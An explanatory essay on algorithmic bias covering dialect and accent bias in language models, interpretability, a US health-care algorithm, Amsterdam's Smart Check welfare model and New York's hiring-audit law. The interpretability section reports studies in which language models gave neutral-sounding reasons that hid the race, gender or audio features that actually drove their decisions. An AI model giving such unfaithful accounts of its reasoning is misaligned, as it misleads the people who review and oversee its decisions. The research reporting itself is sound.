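An applicant's writing style is still visible after the name is removed from an application. UChicago News' *AI is biased against speakers of African American English, study finds* describes a 2024 experiment in which language models gave very positive descriptions of African Americans when researchers asked directly. When given text in African American English, the same kind of model attributed negative traits, less prestigious jobs and more criminal convictions to the speaker.

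Abdullah and Orji (2026) extended the test to Nigeria in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*. They took 260 statements, each in four versions with the same meaning: Standard American English, African American English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. They measured how likely ten models were to use words such as "reliable" or "shady" to describe the speaker as a possible tenant, neighbor or roommate. African American English and Nigerian Pidgin made negative words more likely than Standard American English did, while Nigerian Standard English made them less likely.

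The effects are small, at 0.18 standard deviations for African American English and 0.12 for Pidgin. Changing the dialect moved the probabilities only modestly more than a trivial change, such as saying the person likes red instead of blue. The evidence is stronger for African American English, which made negative words more likely and positive words less likely, while Pidgin made both more likely. In descriptions of a roommate, Pidgin raised the probabilities of "loud" and "quiet" by almost the same amount, which does not look like a coherent stereotype.

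Orji said in Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) that any difference "has to come from the dialect and nothing else". That seems too strong. The models predicted African American English and Pidgin much less well than Standard American English, so some of the effect may come from unfamiliar text rather than prejudice. Abdullah and Orji discuss this possibility and report a correlation of 0.92 between unfamiliarity and negative words, but they calculated it from only four dialect averages. A language model also wrote the Nigerian versions, though two native speakers checked them. The test measured the probabilities of words, and no model had to accept or reject a tenant.

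Models that take speech as input can also respond differently to different accents. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) tested three such models with six accents and found that speakers with Eastern European accents got the least helpful advice. The answers they received won only 31.6% of head-to-head comparisons and lost to those for every other accent. The answers were still polite, and 88% of comparisons for respectfulness ended in a tie. The differences were subtle, and when the automated judge instead picked the best and worst answers from a group, no accent differed reliably from mainstream American English.

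The size of the effect also depends on the task. One part of *VIBE* (2026) used recordings of 24 speakers. Changing the accent shifted the models' responses about four times as much when they gave advice as when they reviewed job candidates, so a test limited to hiring would miss most of the effect.

### Whether people can find bias by looking inside

In 2016 NITRD assumed that people could examine an AI system for bias if its decisions were easy to interpret. Hardt and colleagues gave a good reason to examine how a system makes its decisions. They constructed two credit scores. One partly uses a proxy for group membership, such as the language a family speaks at home. The other uses only income, which in their example directly determines whether someone can repay. Many people would call the first score unfair and accept the second. Yet the scores, groups and repayments follow exactly the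 same statistical pattern in both cases, so comparing error rates cannot distinguish them. An examiner has to know what the features mean and how they are connected to repayment.

An *interpretable model* is simple enough for a person to follow its calculation. A county's model might add two points for every prior arrest and one for a missed court date, and anyone could check the sum. A *post-hoc explanation* comes from a separate method used after the decision. A bank with a complicated model might run a second program to list the features that seem to have mattered most in each case. The list is easy to read, but it may not match how the model reached its decision.

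Language models can write out reasons for their own decisions, but these can be just as unreliable. Karvonen and Marks searched the written reasoning of models that had shown clear racial or gender gaps and found no mention of race or gender. They looked closely at 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the sign of race or gender changed, and the stated reasons still sounded neutral. A recruiter who read only those reasons would have no cause to suspect bias. Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, found a similar problem in six models that grade recorded speech. The models consistently favored louder audio, but the reasons they gave rarely identified the feature of the sound that had changed the grade.

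Interpretable models avoid this mismatch, but people still have to spot problems. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports experiments in which a total of 3,800 participants estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a model. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. Those who saw a short formula were better at working out what the model would predict. But people who saw the formula were worse at noticing when the model had made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

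Bias may be harder to notice than a wrong price. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal et al., 2024) compared models that used a protected feature directly with models that used a proxy for it. Explanations helped people detect the direct bias but not the proxy bias, and in both cases explanations tended to make people agree more with the biased model. Telling people about the bias, or about the link between the proxy and the protected feature, helped with the proxy bias. Interpretability therefore seems most useful to an examiner who already knows what to look for, which is a weaker benefit than the one NITRD hoped for.

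Without such help, people may simply pass on a model's bias. In a newer experiment at the University of Washington, 528 people selected job candidates with the help of a simulated AI system whose racial bias the researchers controlled. Participants showed little bias when they chose alone, but their choices mirrored the system's recommendations when those were biased. The experiment did not test explanations, but its results make human review hard to rely on as the safeguard.

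Because the researchers controlled the recommendations, they can reasonably conclude that the recommendations caused the shift. They cannot tell how a recruiter would behave after using the same software for a year and seeing which hires did well. Paired tests are also limited, because invented candidates do not rewrite their résumés to score better with a screening tool, as real applicants may, and because a result applies only to the model and prompt tested. Among the OpenAI models that Gao and colleagues tested, GPT-3.5-turbo favored White names in 2023, GPT-4o-mini favored Black names in 2024, and GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear preference in 2026. An employer who relied on a two-year-old test could be wrong even about which group the software favors.

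## What happened when systems and rules were put to use

A hospital algorithm in the United States and a welfare model in Amsterdam were both used on real people, and outsiders had enough records to check whom each system selected and how often it was wrong.

### A health-care algorithm that predicted cost

Many US health systems give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. This help is expensive, so they use commercial algorithms to choose who gets it. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used algorithm, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically marked patients for its program if their scores were in the top 3%, and asked doctors to consider anyone else in the top 45%.

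The algorithm did not use race. It predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year, and its scores were well calibrated for cost. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But at the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients cost about $1,800 less per year than white patients with the same number of conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, including transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients. An accurate forecast of spending therefore understated how sick Black patients were. The county court in the earlier example had the same problem when it used arrests as a measure of offenses.

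Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models in the same way, changing only the outcome to be predicted, and tested them on patients left out of the training.

| Outcome the model predicted | Black share of top 3% | Share of all costs in top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
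| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

When a model predicted illness instead of total cost, the Black share of the highest-risk group nearly doubled, even though the model wasn't given anyone's race. The highest-risk group also accounted for more of the illness and less of the spending, which an insurer might count as a loss.

The better-known rise in the Black share of patients above the cutoff, from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a separate simulation. Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The simulation measures the size of the disparity, and none of the models the researchers trained selected a share of Black patients close to 46.5%.

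Doctors corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of enrolled patients, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had drawn patients at random from each level of the score. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each level would have raised the share to 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. It then worked with the researchers to try predicting a combination of health and cost, which cut the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients with the same scores by 84%, from 48,772 to 7,758. This is good evidence that choosing a better outcome to predict can remove most of a measured disparity. However, the analysis used stored records, so it does not show that anyone's health improved. Counting chronic conditions may also miss undiagnosed illnesses in people who rarely see a doctor.

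### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to prevent bias before launch, whereas the manufacturer looked for a fix after outsiders had found the problem. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to decide which welfare applications deserved investigation. Investigators can demand bank records and visit applicants' homes. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), reported jointly by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, cites city figures showing that more than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. The city wanted to investigate fewer applications and find real errors in a higher share of them.

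Its engineers chose an interpretable model and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. The final version used 15 features, such as assets and earlier benefits. It left out gender, nationality and age, and the team tried to avoid proxies such as postal codes.

The city also had to choose a fairness criterion, and it decided to equalize across groups the share of all members who were wrongly flagged, so that each group would bear the same burden of needless investigations. In its account of the methodology, Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives figures for the original model that show how much this choice mattered.

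| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Positive predictive value | 60.4% | 66.7% |

The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, but on the fourth, flags on non-Dutch applicants were right more often than flags on Dutch applicants. The figures imply that 47% of Dutch applicants and 60% of non-Dutch applicants in these data deserved investigation. Because these rates differ, Chouldechova's identity rules out equalizing the predictive values and both error rates between the groups at once. The labels came from caseworkers' judgments, which may have been biased.

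The people the model would score had doubts about the whole project. According to the project history on openresearch.amsterdam, in March 2022 a council of citizens and interest groups advised the city to stop. Its members objected to processing so much personal data to find a small percentage of irregular applications. The city went ahead, although the engineers removed variables that the council considered discriminatory, such as year of birth.

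In a first test on recent applications, staff re-investigated the flagged cases without consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as people with a Western one to be wrongly flagged, and men were 14% more likely than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few institutions do, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

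To correct the model, the engineers gave more weight in the training data to Western applicants who had deserved investigation and to non-Western applicants who had not. The gap in wrongful flags between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. But Lighthouse Reports found that the gap in predictive value between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew, as did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other people.

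In mid-2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the corrected model. According to the journalists, it flagged more people than intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications with real problems. The bias had reversed, with women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than others. The city's evaluation, as summarized on openresearch.amsterdam, found that the model appeared to do better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but the analysis of bias was inconclusive.

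The two accounts of performance are hard to reconcile. Privacy law kept the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists worked from totals that the city calculated for them. The city also could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. "Inconclusive" seems a fair description of the bias findings for a pilot of this size. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 80 of the men. If the rate for women were 22% higher, it would have wrongly flagged about 98 women, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time.

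The model probably flagged too many cases because its cutoff was too low for real cases. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of real ones. Raising the cutoff would have been easy. Lighthouse Reports found no such simple reason why the bias reversed.

The alderman in charge stopped the pilot in November 2023 because the city could not rule out discrimination, and the city council agreed in April 2024. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consulting firm. Applications went back to the caseworkers, although the city had found that their decisions were biased too. The Pulitzer Center reported in June 2025 that the city had repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias.

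Amsterdam was unusually open about all this, but its official disclosure is still misleading. Its *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as out of use but omits the pilot's results. The entry still describes the model as better than staff at choosing cases and fairer on almost all sensitive characteristics.

### New York's bias audits

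Amsterdam chose to measure bias, but New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers to have an independent auditor test certain automated hiring and promotion tools for bias every year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. The law imposes no duties on the software vendor.

The main statistic is the *impact ratio*, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply, and the tool advances 100 men and 84 women. The selection rates are 50% and 42%, so the women's impact ratio is 42/50, or 0.84. Federal agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of disparate impact, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

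The ratio compares selection rates, as demographic parity does, so it does not measure who would have done the job well. For tools that give scores, auditors count how many people in each group score above the median, so an employer that interviews only the top 10% may have a much larger disparity than the published ratio shows.

Missing data can change the result too. If another 40 applicants did not state their sex, and all were women whom the tool rejected, the women's selection rate would be 84 of 240, or 35%, and their ratio would fall to 0.70. If the tool had advanced all 40 women, the ratio would be 1.03. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) applied this kind of calculation to 116 audits published up to November 2024. In the worst case, 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8. The share was 28% under the more realistic assumption that applicants with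 missing data were divided among groups in the same proportions as the rest.

Most employers seem to have published nothing. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human decisions. Two companies with the same software can therefore have different duties, and each decides for itself whether it is covered. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

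The published audits probably give too favorable a picture. In *Null Compliance*, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said some clients paid for an audit and then declined to publish it, perhaps because a bad result could help someone sue them. Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of the audits in their larger collection had at least one ratio below 0.8. The two figures are closer than they look, because an audit with dozens of ratios is counted in the 53% even if only one is low. Some audits used invented data, including applicant scores from a random number generator, which can't show how a tool treats real people.

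New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law was weak. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller. City officials found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same documents. The city relied on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline never reached the responsible department. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

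Local Law 144 provides limited accountability. It requires someone to measure and disclose a hiring tool's impact ratios, but it doesn't require anyone to explain a rejection to the applicant or fix a tool with a poor ratio.

### What model developers disclose

An employer or city that builds on a large AI model also depends on what the model's developer is willing to reveal. Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored developers in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, giving one point for each of 100 items of information that a company discloses. The items cover subjects such as training data, computing power, risks and how people use the model after release.

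The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 41 in December 2025. The researchers had revised the items and added companies, so the fall does not by itself show that the same companies became less transparent. In the 2025 edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. IBM's score suggests that secrecy is largely a choice. The index measures only disclosure, so a developer could score well even if the evidence it published showed that its model was unfair.

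### Duties postponed and enforcement withdrawn

Colorado's 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination went much further than New York's. Companies that built or used AI for important decisions about things like jobs, loans and housing would have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Companies that used the systems would also have had to assess the systems' impact, give reasons for adverse decisions and offer a way to appeal. Lawmakers postponed the start from February to June 2026, and in May 2026 they replaced the law with SB 26-189, which is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The 2024 duties never took effect, so there is no record of whether they would have worked.

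The European Union has also delayed parts of its AI Act. The act treats systems used in hiring, credit scoring and public benefits as high-risk and requires their makers to check training data for bias, keep logs and allow for human oversight. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU moved the date to December 2, 2027.

The US federal government has withdrawn from disparate-impact enforcement, although the laws still exist. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact cases the lowest priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law on job discrimination, then closed its pending disparate-impact cases, and the Federal Trade Commission gave up such enforcement in August 2026. The administration argues that companies afraid of liability for unequal results will make decisions by race to balance their numbers, which is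 itself discrimination. Civil-rights advocates reply that the doctrine does not demand equal results, because an employer can defend a practice that the job requires, and that it allows challenges to unjustified barriers when nobody can prove intent.

The two systems above give some support to both arguments. Amsterdam's engineers weighted people differently by nationality to make the numbers match, which is close to what the administration fears. The repair of the health-care algorithm used race only to detect the problem, and the new models selected sicker patients without using race as an input. Disparate-impact law encourages a search for alternatives like the health-care repair, so the administration's argument is stronger against some methods of removing bias than against measuring it.

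### What private lawsuits can still reach

Job applicants can still sue over disparate impact under federal employment law, because an executive order cannot repeal a statute. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, alleges that employers using Workday's screening software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. In July 2024 a federal court in California dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims proceed. It accepted that a software vendor, which Local Law 144 does not cover, could be liable as an agent of the employers. In May 2025 the court allowed the age claim to go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

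Lawsuits cannot fill every gap that the agencies leave. The Supreme Court held in 2001 that private individuals cannot sue over disparate impact under Title VI, the main law against race discrimination in federally funded programs. Job applicants also need a reason to suspect that software rejected them, and a company that decides Local Law 144 does not cover its tool does not have to tell them about it. The published audits and lawsuits therefore cover only systems that somebody disclosed or discovered, which may differ from the rest.

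Even for a system open to study, records of its decisions do not show what would have happened without it. Amsterdam could have found out by randomly assigning half of the applications to caseworkers and half to Smart Check, then having investigators review a sample from each half, including unflagged applications. With enough applications, this would have shown whether Smart Check or the caseworkers treated people more fairly.
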